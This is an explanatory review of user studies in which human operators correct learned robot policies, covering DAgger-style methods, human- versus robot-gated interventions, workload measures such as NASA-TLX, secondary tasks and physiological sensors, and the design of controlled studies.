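# User studies of human operators correcting robot policies

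## How a person corrects a robot while it works

In user studies of robot correction, a person supervises a robot that runs a learned program and steps in when the program goes wrong. The program, called a policy, turns what the robot senses, such as camera images and the position of its arm, into its next movement. An intervention is an unbroken period in which the person's input changes what the robot does, and a correction is what the person tells or shows the robot during that period.

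In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm to open a kitchen cupboard, pick up a can, place it inside and close the door. They recorded 45 demonstrations by teleoperation, moving the arm remotely with a virtual-reality controller, and trained a policy to reproduce the demonstrators' movements from the images of two cameras. Such policies still fail often. After five rounds of collecting corrections and retraining the policy on them, it completed 40% of its test runs with the standard method of correction and 70% with a variant that blends the operator's commands with the policy's. In *Recova* (2026), a system for several tabletop tasks, the mean success rate rose from 23.8% to 77.5% after training on corrections.

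### Why demonstrations are not enough

Suppose that in all 45 demonstrations the gripper closes around the middle of the can. On one run the policy's movement is a centimetre off and the can tilts. No demonstration contains pictures of a tilted can, so the policy has no examples of what a person would do next. Its next movement is likely to be worse, which makes the next picture even less like the training data, and the can ends up against the edge of the shelf. This mismatch between the situations in training and those in use is called covariate shift. It is a particular problem in robotics because every movement affects what the cameras see next.

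Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quantify how a policy's errors can accumulate over a task. Let ε be the probability that the policy errs at a single step in situations covered by the expert's demonstrations, and let T be the number of steps in the task. If an error had no effect on later steps, the expected number of errors would be Tε. But the first error can occur at any of the T steps and can lead to errors at up to T steps after it, so the bound is T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, Tε is 0.1 and T²ε is 10. The bound is a worst case, but errors do grow that way in some problems.

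More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. When Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game, extra laps by the expert did not reduce the number of falls from the track, because the laps were nearly alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In a second game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, and the learned program got stuck right up against obstacles, where the expert had never been. Those programs were simple linear functions of the image. Policies are far larger now, but *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes the same problem in a vision-language-action model, a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Small errors in grasping or aligning cloth build up over a long fold until the robot is in a situation the demonstrations did not cover. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots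 Before They Make Mistakes*, trained another such model to put a lemon in a drawer. With 10, 20 and 30 demonstrations, it completed 0%, 4% and 0% of its runs. On towel folding, the same increase in demonstrations raised the completion rate from 32% to 60%.

### From labelling to taking control

Ross and colleagues' remedy was DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The developers train a first policy on demonstrations and let the robot run it. They record the situations it reaches, including the tilted can, and ask the expert which movement would have been right in each. They add these labelled situations to the earlier data, retrain, and repeat. The expected number of errors then grows with uTε, where u is the most that a single error can add to that number if the expert acts correctly from then on. Where an expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the quadratic growth disappears.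 In the kart game, the program stopped falling off the track after 15 repetitions of about 1,000 labelled images each.

Labelling is hard for people, however. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, calculate that a 30-second task with 20 robot commands a second yields 600 situations to label for every run. For each one, the expert has to estimate a precise movement of the robot's arm without making it. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, explain why the labels would also be poor. People steer by acting, seeing how the machine responds and adjusting. In the plainest form of DAgger, the robot never executes the expert's commands, so the expert gets no feedback from them. In another form, control switches randomly between expert and policy from one step to the next, which feels like a lag in the controls and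 invites overcorrection. In Kelly and colleagues' driving simulation, DAgger became unstable in later repetitions, as the expert's share of control shrank. They hypothesize that the perceived lag was the cause.

Their alternative, HG-DAgger (the letters stand for "human-gated"), gives the expert control outright. The robot's command at each moment is

π(x) = g(x) · π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) · π_N(o)

where π_H is what the human does, π_N is what the policy outputs, and g is a switch that the human operates: 1 while the human has control, 0 otherwise. The human responds to the full situation x, the policy only to its sensor readings o. Since g is never anything between 0 and 1, every intervention is a takeover, in which the operator's commands fully replace the policy's. Only the stretches with g = 1 become training data. On a test car driving among simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had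 no collisions and never left the road in the 5,000 recorded samples. The DAgger policy did each once, and a policy with demonstrations alone had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues themselves consider this too little driving for statistical weight. They add that the method does not suit settings where a person cannot recognise danger and react quickly, which makes the operator's own performance a condition for everything else.

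### One intervention, step by step

While the policy moves the arm toward the can, the operator monitors the robot, which means watching it without acting on it. This takes attention on good runs as well as bad ones. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) list the need for constant monitoring among the limitations of their system in *Robot Learning on the Job*. The operator also has to predict the policy's next movement, which is invisible until the arm makes it. To spare operators this effort, Jiang and colleagues built a headset display that draws the gripper's planned path for the next second and a half into the real scene. Their experiments measured how well the policies performed but not how tired the operators were.

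When the can tilts, the operator has to notice. Liu and colleagues estimated, from a single operator, that the human response comes about two seconds, or some 15 robot actions, after the bad behaviour, and the arm keeps moving during that time. Many current policies make timely correction harder because they issue movements in batches, so the robot may have executed part of a bad batch before its consequences show. The cupboard policy, for example, computes 16 movements at a time, and the robot executes 8 before the next computation.

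An operator who notices trouble must still decide whether to act, since a tilted can may land upright. The operators of *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a model for tabletop work, step in when execution stalls, errs or becomes unsafe, while those of *DeMaVLA* do so when the robot enters an "unsafe, unstable, or clearly suboptimal state". Rules like these leave the threshold to the operator, who may interrupt needlessly or wait until the can falls, and these decisions should not be expected to be consistent. A reviewer of an intervention method by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) objected to the assumption that an expert takes over as soon as the robot leaves a fixed zone of acceptable behaviour, arguing that real people are inconsistent.

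When an operator takes control, there is a context switch: control passes from the robot to the human, who must turn to the robot. In Kelly and colleagues' car, the driver took control by turning the steering wheel. Mandlekar and colleagues' operators held down a button on a smartphone and moved the phone. Jiang and colleagues' operators squeezed a trigger on a hand controller, and the software treated the hand's position at that instant as the starting point so that the arm did not jump. Robot hands with many joints need more preparation. The system in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) lets the operator rewind the robot to a point in the last five seconds and displays the operator's pose beside the robot's so that the operator can match them. It then takes two seconds to move the hand gradually from one set of commands to the other. Each safeguard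 requires time and attention before the correction begins.

The correction itself takes effort and skill. The operator has to straighten the can and steer it over the edge of the shelf with a gripper that can move in three directions and turn about three axes. Smith and colleagues observe that people rarely control all six motions at once.

The operator hands control back by letting go of the trigger, but must first judge whether the policy can cope from there. An operator who lets go too early will soon have to intervene again, and one who holds on too long does work that the policy could have done. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, call such decisions unintuitive and unreliable for people. Jiang and colleagues display the policy's planned path throughout the takeover, and the operator lets go once the path looks right. In the system for many-jointed hands, the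 operator finishes the task manually and so never has to decide when to hand back.

Operator burden consists of monitoring, deciding, switching and correcting. Hoque and colleagues' formula for it includes switches and time spent correcting, but not monitoring.

### Who decides that an intervention begins

Control is human-gated when the operator watches the robot and decides when to start and end an intervention, as in HG-DAgger. It is robot-gated when the system triggers interventions and, often, ends them. Hoque and colleagues' robot-gated system calls the operator when the situation differs too much from the training data or when its estimated chance of success falls too low. It resumes control when the operator's commands roughly match the policy's and the estimated risk has dropped.

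Robot gating shifts the work of watching for problems and deciding when to intervene from the operator to the software, but the operator must then accept interruptions at times the software chooses. Liu and colleagues kept human gating because they wanted every task to succeed and did not want that to depend on a detector. Hoque and colleagues argue that a person who must watch one robot continuously cannot look after many. Studies comparing the two approaches have mixed results on which burdens the operator less. Some developers are trying to automate more of the operator's job. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learned program decides when to intervene, supplies the corrective movement and returns control, and a person takes over only as a backup.

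### Rescuing the task and producing data

An intervention in the cupboard task can get the can onto the shelf and give developers a record of how to handle a tilted can, which they can use to train the next policy. Liu and colleagues pursued both goals and scored them separately. The human and robot together completed every task, and the researchers measured learning by how often the new policy succeeded alone.

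A correction that saves the task can still be poor training data, because the operator may hesitate, jerk the arm or nudge a can into place with the side of the gripper, and a policy trained on the recording can learn to do the same. Developers therefore select which data to train on. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers 96 robots, uses as training targets only the movement sequences that a human supplied from beginning to end, to reduce the hesitation and abrupt adjustments around the switch between robot and human control. *Meituan-Robotics-0* keeps corrections only from runs that succeeded. Liu and colleagues give no weight to the robot's last 15 actions before a takeover, since they treat the operator's decision to step in as a sign that those actions were bad. Spencer and colleagues infer that the robot's behaviour was good enough to keep when the expert could have intervened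 and did not.

The right time to correct a robot also depends on whether the aim is to rescue it or to train its policy. A correction that starts after the can has tilted is enough for a rescue, but it contains a recovery as well as the task. Jiang and colleagues found that policies trained on such corrections often made recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong, roughly ten times as often as policies trained on corrections that came before the error.

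Methods also differ in whether they train on the robot's own movements. HG-DAgger discards them. Mandlekar and colleagues argued that the next policy may then behave very differently from the last and make new mistakes. Their method, intervention-weighted regression, keeps the human's and the robot's movements in separate datasets and draws equally from both during training. If the human supplied a tenth of the recorded steps, each of those steps counts nine times as much as a robot step. The corrections dominate at difficult points, such as the edge of the shelf, and the robot's own data keep its behaviour stable elsewhere. With three operators on a simulated coffee-machine task, the method succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 69.6% for HG-DAgger. The policy was a small network that received the exact positions of the objects rather than camera images.

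Developers still use the equal split but change what fills the second half. *FlowDAgger* (2026) sets a fixed share for corrections and fills the rest only with the robot's successful runs. Smith and colleagues followed the original recipe in simulation. On the real arm, however, training on stretches without intervention made the policy worse, probably because the robot's unassisted movements were worse there, so they filled that half with the original demonstrations instead.

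## Measuring interventions and operator workload

Software can log when an operator takes control of a robot and for how long, but not how closely the operator was watching beforehand or how tiring the work was. Studies of robot correction therefore combine log data with questionnaires, secondary tasks and physiological sensors. Which of two methods performs better can depend on the measure used.

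Measures taken from logs alone gave conflicting results in a simulated experiment from Hoque and colleagues' ThriftyDAgger paper. An operator used a keyboard to help a robot arm pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. The policies were small networks that received the arm's joint angles and the ring's position, not camera images, and started from 30 demonstrations. Each method then collected corrections over 10,000 steps of human and robot control, in episodes (attempts at the task) of at most 175 steps.

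HG-DAgger let the operator decide when to intervene, while the other three methods were robot-gated, meaning that the robot decided when to call the operator. SafeDAgger calls the operator when a learned model predicts that the robot's next action will differ too much from the operator's, and hands control back when the predicted difference is no longer too large. LazyDAgger keeps the operator in control until the actual difference is small, which makes interventions longer. ThriftyDAgger calls the operator in unfamiliar or risky situations. The table gives means per successful episode during training and the final policy's successes in 100 runs without help. Intervention share is the number of operator actions divided by the total number of actions.

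| Method | Interventions | Operator actions | Robot actions | Intervention share | Successes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 88.8 | 18% | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 102.1 | 11% | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 97.1 | 17% | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 60.0 | 42% | 73 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the operator least but required the most actions from them, so its workload ranking depends on which of the two is measured.

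### What the log records

The number of interventions per episode shows how often the operator had to turn to the robot. It does not measure how long each intervention lasted, which was about 50 actions with ThriftyDAgger and 5 with SafeDAgger. The count also depends on the rule for when an intervention ends. In *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a system that combines a vision-language-action model's commands with gamepad input, the policy regains full control whenever the input falls below a small threshold. If an operator stops for a moment to look at the gripper and then resumes, this rule produces two interventions, while software that waited a second before handing back control would record only one.

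Operator actions are the steps that the operator commands, and they have no fixed duration. In the peg task, the simulation paused until the operator pressed a key, so ten seconds of hesitation followed by a keystroke counted as one action. In a fabric-folding experiment in *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021), one action was a complete pick-and-place movement that the operator specified by pointing and clicking. Action counts are therefore comparable within an experiment but rarely between experiments.

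Intervention share, the percentage of task time during which the operator gives input, allows comparison between tasks of different lengths. Liu and colleagues define operator workload as the expected proportion of steps under human control. But their operators watched the robot continuously, so an operator with a 10% share would still be occupied all the time. The share also falls if the policy becomes slower. Twenty corrective actions make up 20% of a 100-step episode but 10% of a 200-step one, even though the operator makes the same number of corrections and watches for twice as long.

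Operators who give input for less of the time do not necessarily find the work easier. In the simulated part of Zhou and colleagues' study, 14 participants used a form of blending that gave equal weight to their commands and the policy's. They gave input for 46.5% of the time, compared with 100% in ordinary teleoperation, but their mean workload rating was higher, at 53.1 out of 100 compared with 49.0. This was probably because one task required a long movement in the opposite direction to the policy's, and equal weighting let the policy cancel much of what the participants were trying to do.

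Active operator time is the time the operator spends controlling the robot. It includes hesitation during control, which action counts miss, but both measures exclude time spent only watching. In the ThriftyDAgger paper's user study, participants using HG-DAgger controlled the robots for 533 seconds of a 793-second session and had to watch them throughout.

Robot idle time is the time a robot stands still waiting for its operator. It measures lost production more than human effort, and it limits fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep working. A low figure may mean that the operator had little to do or was rushing from one robot to the next. Under human gating the measure has little meaning, because a robot in trouble keeps failing until someone notices instead of stopping to wait.

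In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used a related measure, recovery time, which runs from an alert until the robot is exploring effectively again. In their simulation, artificial users answered every alert immediately, so recovery time depended only on how well the help worked. When 20 people supervised a real four-legged robot, recovery time also included their reaction time. It averaged 14.0 seconds with alerts from a fixed rule and 11.0 seconds with alerts from a learned program, but the difference was not statistically significant.

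The same study measures the area explored per alert. This ratio includes ground that the robot covered unaided, so a system can raise its score by issuing fewer alerts, even if its alerts do no good. Jiang and colleagues therefore describe it as a measure of efficiency over the whole mission, not of the effect of an alert.

### Which episodes enter the average

The peg-task averages cover only successful episodes. Hoque and colleagues excluded failed episodes because they often run to the 175-step limit, which would inflate the action counts of methods that fail often. But the averages therefore also omit the operator's work in failed episodes.

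The paper reports that SafeDAgger called the operator 334 times in 73 episodes, 48 of them successful. The successful episodes averaged 3.89 interventions each, or about 187 in total. The remaining 147, or 44% of all interventions, came in the 25 failures, at nearly six per episode. SafeDAgger's average across all episodes was therefore 4.6 interventions.

For LazyDAgger the error has the opposite sign. It averaged 1.46 interventions in successful episodes but 1.22 over all 67 episodes, because its failed episodes had fewer interventions. An episode can fail because the system did not call the operator. LazyDAgger failed in two of ten runs of the fabric-folding task, both times for this reason.

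Completion times have the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues average them over successful runs only. In simulation, the vision-language-action model working alone averaged 13.3 seconds, compared with 17.8 to 21.4 seconds for the methods that combined it with a person, but it completed only 8.3% of its runs.

Dividing the operator's total work by the number of successes accounts for the work spent on failed attempts. By this measure, SafeDAgger required 7.0 interventions and 32 actions per success, and ThriftyDAgger required 1.1 interventions and 55 actions. Fixed-length sessions also remove the bias, because failures cannot make them longer and researchers can count everything that happens. The sessions with the four-legged robot, for example, each lasted ten minutes.

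### A formula for the cost of interventions

Counting interventions ranks the methods differently from counting actions, so a comparison needs a common unit. The LazyDAgger paper expresses both in time. One timestep is the time the operator needs for one action, and each change of control, in either direction, is assumed to take L timesteps. If an operator takes over ten times for two actions each, control changes 20 times and the operator needs 20L + 20 timesteps. An operator who takes over twice for ten actions each needs only 4L + 20. Both perform 20 actions, but the second loses much less time if changing control is slow.

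The ThriftyDAgger paper treats the two changes in each intervention as a pair. C is the number of context switches from robot to human, which equals the number of interventions. L is now the time lost in both directions together, and I is the mean number of actions per intervention. One intervention costs L + I, so C interventions cost

B = C(L + I) = CL + CI

The product CI is the total number of operator actions, which the table already gives. The costs per successful episode are therefore:

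- ThriftyDAgger: 0.88L + 43.6
- SafeDAgger: 3.89L + 19.8
- HG-DAgger: 1.49L + 20.3

ThriftyDAgger requires 23.8 more operator actions than SafeDAgger but 3.01 fewer switches, so its total burden is lower only if a switch takes more than about 8 timesteps (23.8 / 3.01). Compared with HG-DAgger, it requires 23.3 more actions and only 0.61 fewer switches, so a switch would have to take more than about 38 timesteps for ThriftyDAgger to have the lower burden. If a switch takes 20 timesteps, the burden is 50 timesteps for HG-DAgger, 61 for ThriftyDAgger and 98 for SafeDAgger.

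Neither paper sets a value for L. In the ThriftyDAgger user study, participants took about two seconds per action, which would put the thresholds at roughly 16 and 76 seconds. An operator sitting at the controls probably switches in less than 16 seconds. One who has to put down other work and walk over to the robot, as in an example from the LazyDAgger paper, might need more than a minute. The better method can therefore differ between a control room and a factory floor, even with the same training results.

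In the LazyDAgger paper, Hoque and colleagues call this threshold the cutoff latency and report it for each experiment. In ten runs of fabric folding, SafeDAgger's rules produced 53 changes of control and 34 operator actions, while LazyDAgger's produced 21 changes and 43 actions. The cutoff is (43 − 34) / (53 − 21), or 0.28 timesteps, so LazyDAgger placed less burden on the operator in almost any realistic setting. On three simulated walking and running tasks, with a trained program standing in for the operator, the cutoffs were 0, 4.3 and 7.6. These cutoffs count each direction of a control change separately, so they must be doubled to compare them with the ThriftyDAgger thresholds.

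Such a threshold is less reliable when the difference in interventions is small. Counting all episodes instead of only the successful ones moves the threshold against SafeDAgger from 7.9 to 7.6 timesteps, but moves the one against HG-DAgger from 38 to 54. The HG-DAgger calculation divides by a difference of about half an intervention per episode, which is smaller than the variation between episodes, so the figure of 38 is best read as a rough sign that the threshold is high. In a second simulated task, stacking blocks, SafeDAgger needed more interventions and more actions than ThriftyDAgger, so ThriftyDAgger was less work for the operator whatever the value of L.

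The formula also doesn't measure what the work achieves. LazyDAgger's operator workload on the peg task is 1.46L + 13.2, which is lower than ThriftyDAgger's when each switch adds fewer than about 52 timesteps. But its policy succeeded without help in 48 of 100 runs, compared with 73 for ThriftyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger's operator supplied more training data, about 4,150 corrective actions compared with about 1,000 for LazyDAgger. The kind of data mattered as well. HG-DAgger reached 57 successes with 4,392 human actions, including the original demonstrations, while a policy trained on 4,004 actions from demonstrations alone reached 24.

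### The missing cost of monitoring

C(L + I) leaves out monitoring, so it counts no workload between interventions, whether the operator is reading a book or watching the gripper. This is a fair approximation for a robot-gated system if the operator trusts it to call for help, but in a human-gated system the operator has to monitor the robot, so the formula leaves out most of the session.

In the ThriftyDAgger paper's tests of the trained policies, the HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger policies each completed all 20 runs of the peg task with an operator available to help. The HG-DAgger runs needed 23 interventions and 342 operator actions in total, and the ThriftyDAgger runs needed 27 and 426. HG-DAgger is lower on both counts, so the formula gives it a lower workload for every possible value of L.

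But the HG-DAgger operator also had to watch the robot take 2,071 steps. With L at 8 timesteps, the formula gives a burden of 526 for HG-DAgger and 642 for ThriftyDAgger, not counting watching. If watching a step takes a fraction w of the effort of commanding one, HG-DAgger's burden rises by 2,071w, and the two burdens are equal when w is 116 / 2,071, or about 0.06. If watching takes even a tenth as much effort as steering, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden. This calculation assumes that the ThriftyDAgger operator does not watch the robot between calls, but an operator who distrusted the system would watch it.

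Logs don't record operator workload, so researchers have to estimate it by asking operators how demanding the session was or by finding out what else they could have done during it.

### The NASA-TLX questionnaire

Most robot teleoperation studies have operators rate their workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), according to *Breaking Down the Barriers* (2024). Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed it at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. After a task, the participant rates it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. A low rating on the performance scale has to mean success, so if a questionnaire asks "how successful were you?" and high means very successful, researchers must reverse the answer before averaging, or success will count as workload.

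*Cognitive Load and Productivity Implications in Human-Chatbot Interaction* (2021) describes the original procedure, in which participants also weight the six scales. The scales form 15 pairs, and for each pair the participant chooses the scale that mattered more in the task. Each scale appears in five pairs, so its weight is between 0 and 5, and the weights add up to 15. The weighted score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. The raw score is the mean of the six ratings.

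Suppose an operator corrects the cupboard robot first with a joystick and then with a virtual-reality controller held in the air, and gives these ratings:

| Scale | Weight | Joystick | Virtual-reality controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 70 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Temporal demand | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Performance | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Effort | 3 | 60 | 60 |
| Frustration | 4 | 80 | 80 |
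| Raw score | | 50 | 50 |
| Weighted score | | 64 | 54 |

For the joystick, the weighted score is (350 + 0 + 80 + 30 + 180 + 320) / 15 = 64. The two devices appear equally demanding in the raw scores because the virtual-reality controller's lower mental demand cancels out its higher physical demand. The virtual-reality controller has the better weighted score because this operator gave physical demand a weight of zero. The trade-off between mental and physical demand is visible only in the separate scales.

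Most researchers now use the raw score. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), weighting takes time and its benefit is unclear, but Hart has argued that the weights make the questionnaire considerably more sensitive. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) reports that the two scores correlate highly in some cases and can differ greatly in others. Either score works for comparing conditions within a study, but which one the researchers used matters when comparing results between studies.

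The length of the rating scale matters too. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), a study of robot help with medication, used ratings from 1 to 10 and converted them to a 0-to-100 scale by subtracting 1, dividing by 9 and multiplying by 100. This turns a rating of 5.5 into 50, whereas multiplying by 10 would have made it 55 and raised the lowest possible score from 0 to 10. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) reports means of 9.66 and 11.87 on a 21-point scale, a gap equal to about 11 points out of 100.

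#### What the score can hide

A single score can obscure the particular sources of workload, one of the criticisms collected in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*. It can also dilute a real effect. The human-swarm study notes that automation may lower mental demand and effort while time pressure stays the same, because every condition has the same time limit. If two of the six ratings fall by 30 points and the others do not change, the raw score falls by only 10. The study adds that short, game-like trials can compress ratings, making moderate differences hard to detect. Many robot-correction experiments use trials of under a minute.

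Workload ratings may reflect task success as well as effort. In Zhou and colleagues' study on a real arm, participants completed 77.4% of runs when they could take over from the policy, with a mean workload score of 36.2, and 34.5% when they did everything themselves, with a mean score of 53.8. Operators who keep failing are likely to give worse ratings for performance and frustration even if steering takes no more effort. Some of the 17.6-point difference may therefore reflect failure. Reporting ratings for each scale alongside success rates would help separate the effects of failure and effort.

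The timing of a questionnaire affects what participants can remember. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 people complete 12 trials, with two methods of controlling an arm and three levels of an additional listening task. Participants filled in the questionnaire once for each control method, after all 12 trials. Their scores can show which method felt easier overall, but not whether the listening task made either one feel harder. A questionnaire after every condition would show this, but would interrupt participants more often.

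The questionnaire, however, captures burdens on the operator that the log misses. Participants supervising the four-legged robot gave a mean workload rating of 51.5 when it never sent alerts, 43.8 with alerts from the fixed rule and 39.5 with learned alerts. Counting only interruptions would have ranked the condition without alerts best, since each alert interrupts the operator. Participants said that alerts spared them some of the continuous checking. The robot also explored more ground with the learned alerts, so relief at a better result may also have lowered the ratings. Conventional planning software controlled the robot's movement, and only the decision to send an alert was learned.

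#### Studies that ask only one or two questions

Some studies use only part of the NASA-TLX questionnaire. In the ThriftyDAgger user study, participants rated only mental demand and frustration, from 1 to 5, after trying all four methods. Such ratings can support claims about mental demand and frustration, but they cannot be used to calculate a NASA-TLX score and do not measure time pressure, physical strain or effort.

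In the invented example above, the mean of mental demand and frustration is 75 for the joystick and 60 for the virtual-reality controller. Researchers who asked only about those two would report a clear improvement and miss the extra physical demand that cancels it in the full raw score. The omission is serious when the conditions differ in something the researchers did not ask about. For instance, a robot that calls for help at unpredictable moments may create time pressure, and one that needs long corrections may tire the operator's arm.

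### Secondary tasks

A secondary task measures spare attention more directly. The operator does a second job while supervising the robot, and worse performance on that job suggests that supervision is taking more attention. Unlike a count of interventions, this method can measure the attention an operator spends watching the robot without intervening.

An experiment by He and colleagues shows why researchers have to score both the robot task and the secondary task. Participants moved rocks with a simulated arm in virtual reality. In one condition they steered the arm continuously with a joystick. In the other they looked at a rock or a target area and pressed a button, and a fixed program, not a learned policy, carried out the movement. The secondary task was to respond to spoken messages that came every 8 to 15 seconds. At the easier level, participants acknowledged a routine message with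 either of two buttons. At the harder level, they pressed one button for low oxygen and the other for high temperature.

The researchers calculated the dual-task cost, which is the percentage by which the main task slows down when the second one is added:

dual-task cost = (time with messages − time without messages) / time without messages × 100%

If moving a rock takes 40 seconds without messages and 46 with them, the messages increase the time by 15%. Dividing by the time without messages matters because joystick control was much slower to begin with, averaging 47.7 seconds per rock compared with 18.4.

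The researchers detected no difference between the control methods in how quickly or accurately participants answered the messages. But the messages slowed the arm work more under joystick control. The ratio of time with messages to time without them was 8% higher than with gaze control. The answer scores alone would have suggested that both methods left the same amount of attention free. Participants apparently prioritized the listening task over the robot task. With different instructions about which task came first, the effect might have appeared in their answers.

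The secondary task also determines which mental capacity a study measures. He et al. chose sounds so that participants could keep their eyes on the arm, following a theory that tasks interfere more when they draw on the same mental resources. Because watching a policy is mainly visual, a listening task may underestimate how much supervision would interfere with reading or inspecting parts, which are more typical of what a robot operator might do in the meantime.

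Researchers can use a secondary task to compare conditions only if participants perform it in all of them and the scores are reported. In the ThriftyDAgger study, participants played a card-matching game in the robot-gated conditions but not in the human-gated one, where they had to watch continuously, so the game does not measure how much attention human gating took. In the study with the four-legged robot, participants also checked the robot's labels for objects in photographs. This made the supervision more realistic, but the results table has no score for it, and the evidence about workload comes from the questionnaire.

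### Pupils, heart rate and brain activity

Questionnaires come after the event, and a second job changes the work that researchers want to study. Body sensors promise a continuous record without either drawback. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and cameras in glasses or a headset can follow them many times a second. Pupil size varies so much between people, however, that researchers compare it with each person's own baseline. In *Physiological Measures of the Mental Workload* (2025), a study of people wearing a powered suit for the legs, the measure was the percentage change:

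change in pupil size = (current diameter − baseline diameter) / baseline diameter × 100%

A pupil that widens from 3.0 to 3.3 millimetres has changed by 10%. Light affects pupil size much more than mental effort does, so changes in pupil size may not reflect workload if one interface has a brighter display than another or if the operator keeps looking between a dark screen and a lit robot.

Heart rate is easy to record but hard to interpret, because it rises with physical effort as well as mental strain. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) describes software that estimates several kinds of workload from wearable sensors, using heart rate to estimate both mental load and whole-body movement. Other signals are needed to tell the two apart, such as pupil diameter for mental load, and breathing rate and posture for movement. If an operator watches quietly and then takes over by swinging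 a controller through the air, their heart rate may rise only because their arm has started to move.

*Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Contact-Rich Physical Human-Robot Interaction Under Varying Environmental Conditions* (2026) separately estimates physical workload from electrical activity in the arm muscles, mental workload from the pupils, and bodily arousal from the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. A correction method could lower one of these components of workload and raise another, just as it can with the NASA-TLX scales.

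EEG (electroencephalography) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It reflects mental work more directly than heartbeat does, but blinks and movements of the jaw and neck produce electrical signals that can obscure it, and operators often blink and move while scanning screens and using a controller. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier teleoperation research has combined EEG with behaviour and other body signals to improve estimates of the operator's state.

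In their own experiment, Kenan and colleagues had eight pairs of people drive a simulated ground robot and fly a simulated drone through a nuclear power station to shut off a radiation source and recover a rescue dummy. The researchers recorded blink rate, face temperature and skin conductance, but not EEG, and participants completed the NASA-TLX questionnaire after each condition. With a shared display, the mean NASA-TLX score was 38.2 when partners sat together and 57.7 when they worked apart. The researchers describe the physiological indicators as consistent with that difference.

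This is encouraging but not strong evidence that sensors could replace the questionnaire. Two measures can both rise from one condition to another for different reasons. For example, partners who work apart have to coordinate by talking, and speech can itself affect breathing and skin conductance. The conductance sensors were on the dominant hand, which operators need for the controls, so movement may have affected the readings. A stricter test would be whether the people whose signals changed most also reported the largest change in workload, but 16 participants are few for that.

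Researchers can also test a sensor by varying the workload and checking whether the signal changes with it. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* simulated the supervision of a human-robot team and varied how often tasks arrived to create too little work, a normal amount and too much. The condition with too little work is relevant to robot correction because a policy that rarely fails leaves its operator watching for long stretches. None of these sensor studies had people supervising a learned robot policy, where quiet watching alternates with sudden takeovers and a sensor has to distinguish attention from boredom while the operator sits still.

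## Designing a controlled study of robot correction

A controlled study has people correct a robot under two or more conditions and keeps everything else as similar as possible. This is hard with robots that learn, because their behaviour depends on the corrections they have received. The people also change as they get better with the controls, learn what the robot tends to get wrong, and tire. When two influences change together, they are confounded, and researchers can't tell which one made the difference. Most design decisions remove one confound but either introduce another or limit what the study can measure.

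### Whether the robot learns during the session

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) retrained a real robot arm's policy while the participants were present. Ten people helped the arm push an octagonal block through the matching hole in a box. In one part of the study, they supervised five attempts before a single retraining. In another, they supervised five rounds of two attempts, with retraining after each round. A study needs some version of this design to measure whether a person's corrections reduce that same person's later work.

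By the fifth round, however, each participant is supervising a different policy from the one they started with and has had more practice. If interventions fall from ten to four, the robot may have improved, or the participant may have become quicker or more tolerant. Researchers can separate these explanations by bringing back the original policy at the end without telling the participant. If interventions have fallen with that policy too, the change came from the participant.

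Comparing two correction methods adds another confound. After the first retraining, each method's users supervise a different policy, trained on that method's corrections. A difference in workload could then come from the method or from the policy it produced. Smith and colleagues compared the timing of interventions only in the first round because retraining had changed how the policies failed.

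The robot can also differ between participants if it retains what each one taught it. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026), six people corrected a robot in ordinary language while a large language model wrote and rewrote its program. The system stored rules from each person's corrections as the robot learned to stand a cup upright. In some conditions, it reused those rules on a second task, standing a pasta box on a shelf. Reusing the rules resembles real use, but a participant who gave few corrections on the first task then worked with a less prepared robot on the second.

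A frozen policy, which does not change during the study, avoids these problems. Smith and colleagues had participants correct the original policy and a version retrained once on corrections from trained demonstrators. All participants corrected the same two policies, and nobody had to wait for retraining. The design measures what correcting the robot is like at two stages of its development but, as the researchers acknowledge, not how the effects of a novice's own corrections build up from round to round.

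A frozen policy can still behave differently for different participants. In the cupboard task, the can's starting position varied by up to 11 centimetres along each axis, so one participant may have seen more failures than another. Giving everyone the same list of starting positions reduces this variation between participants.

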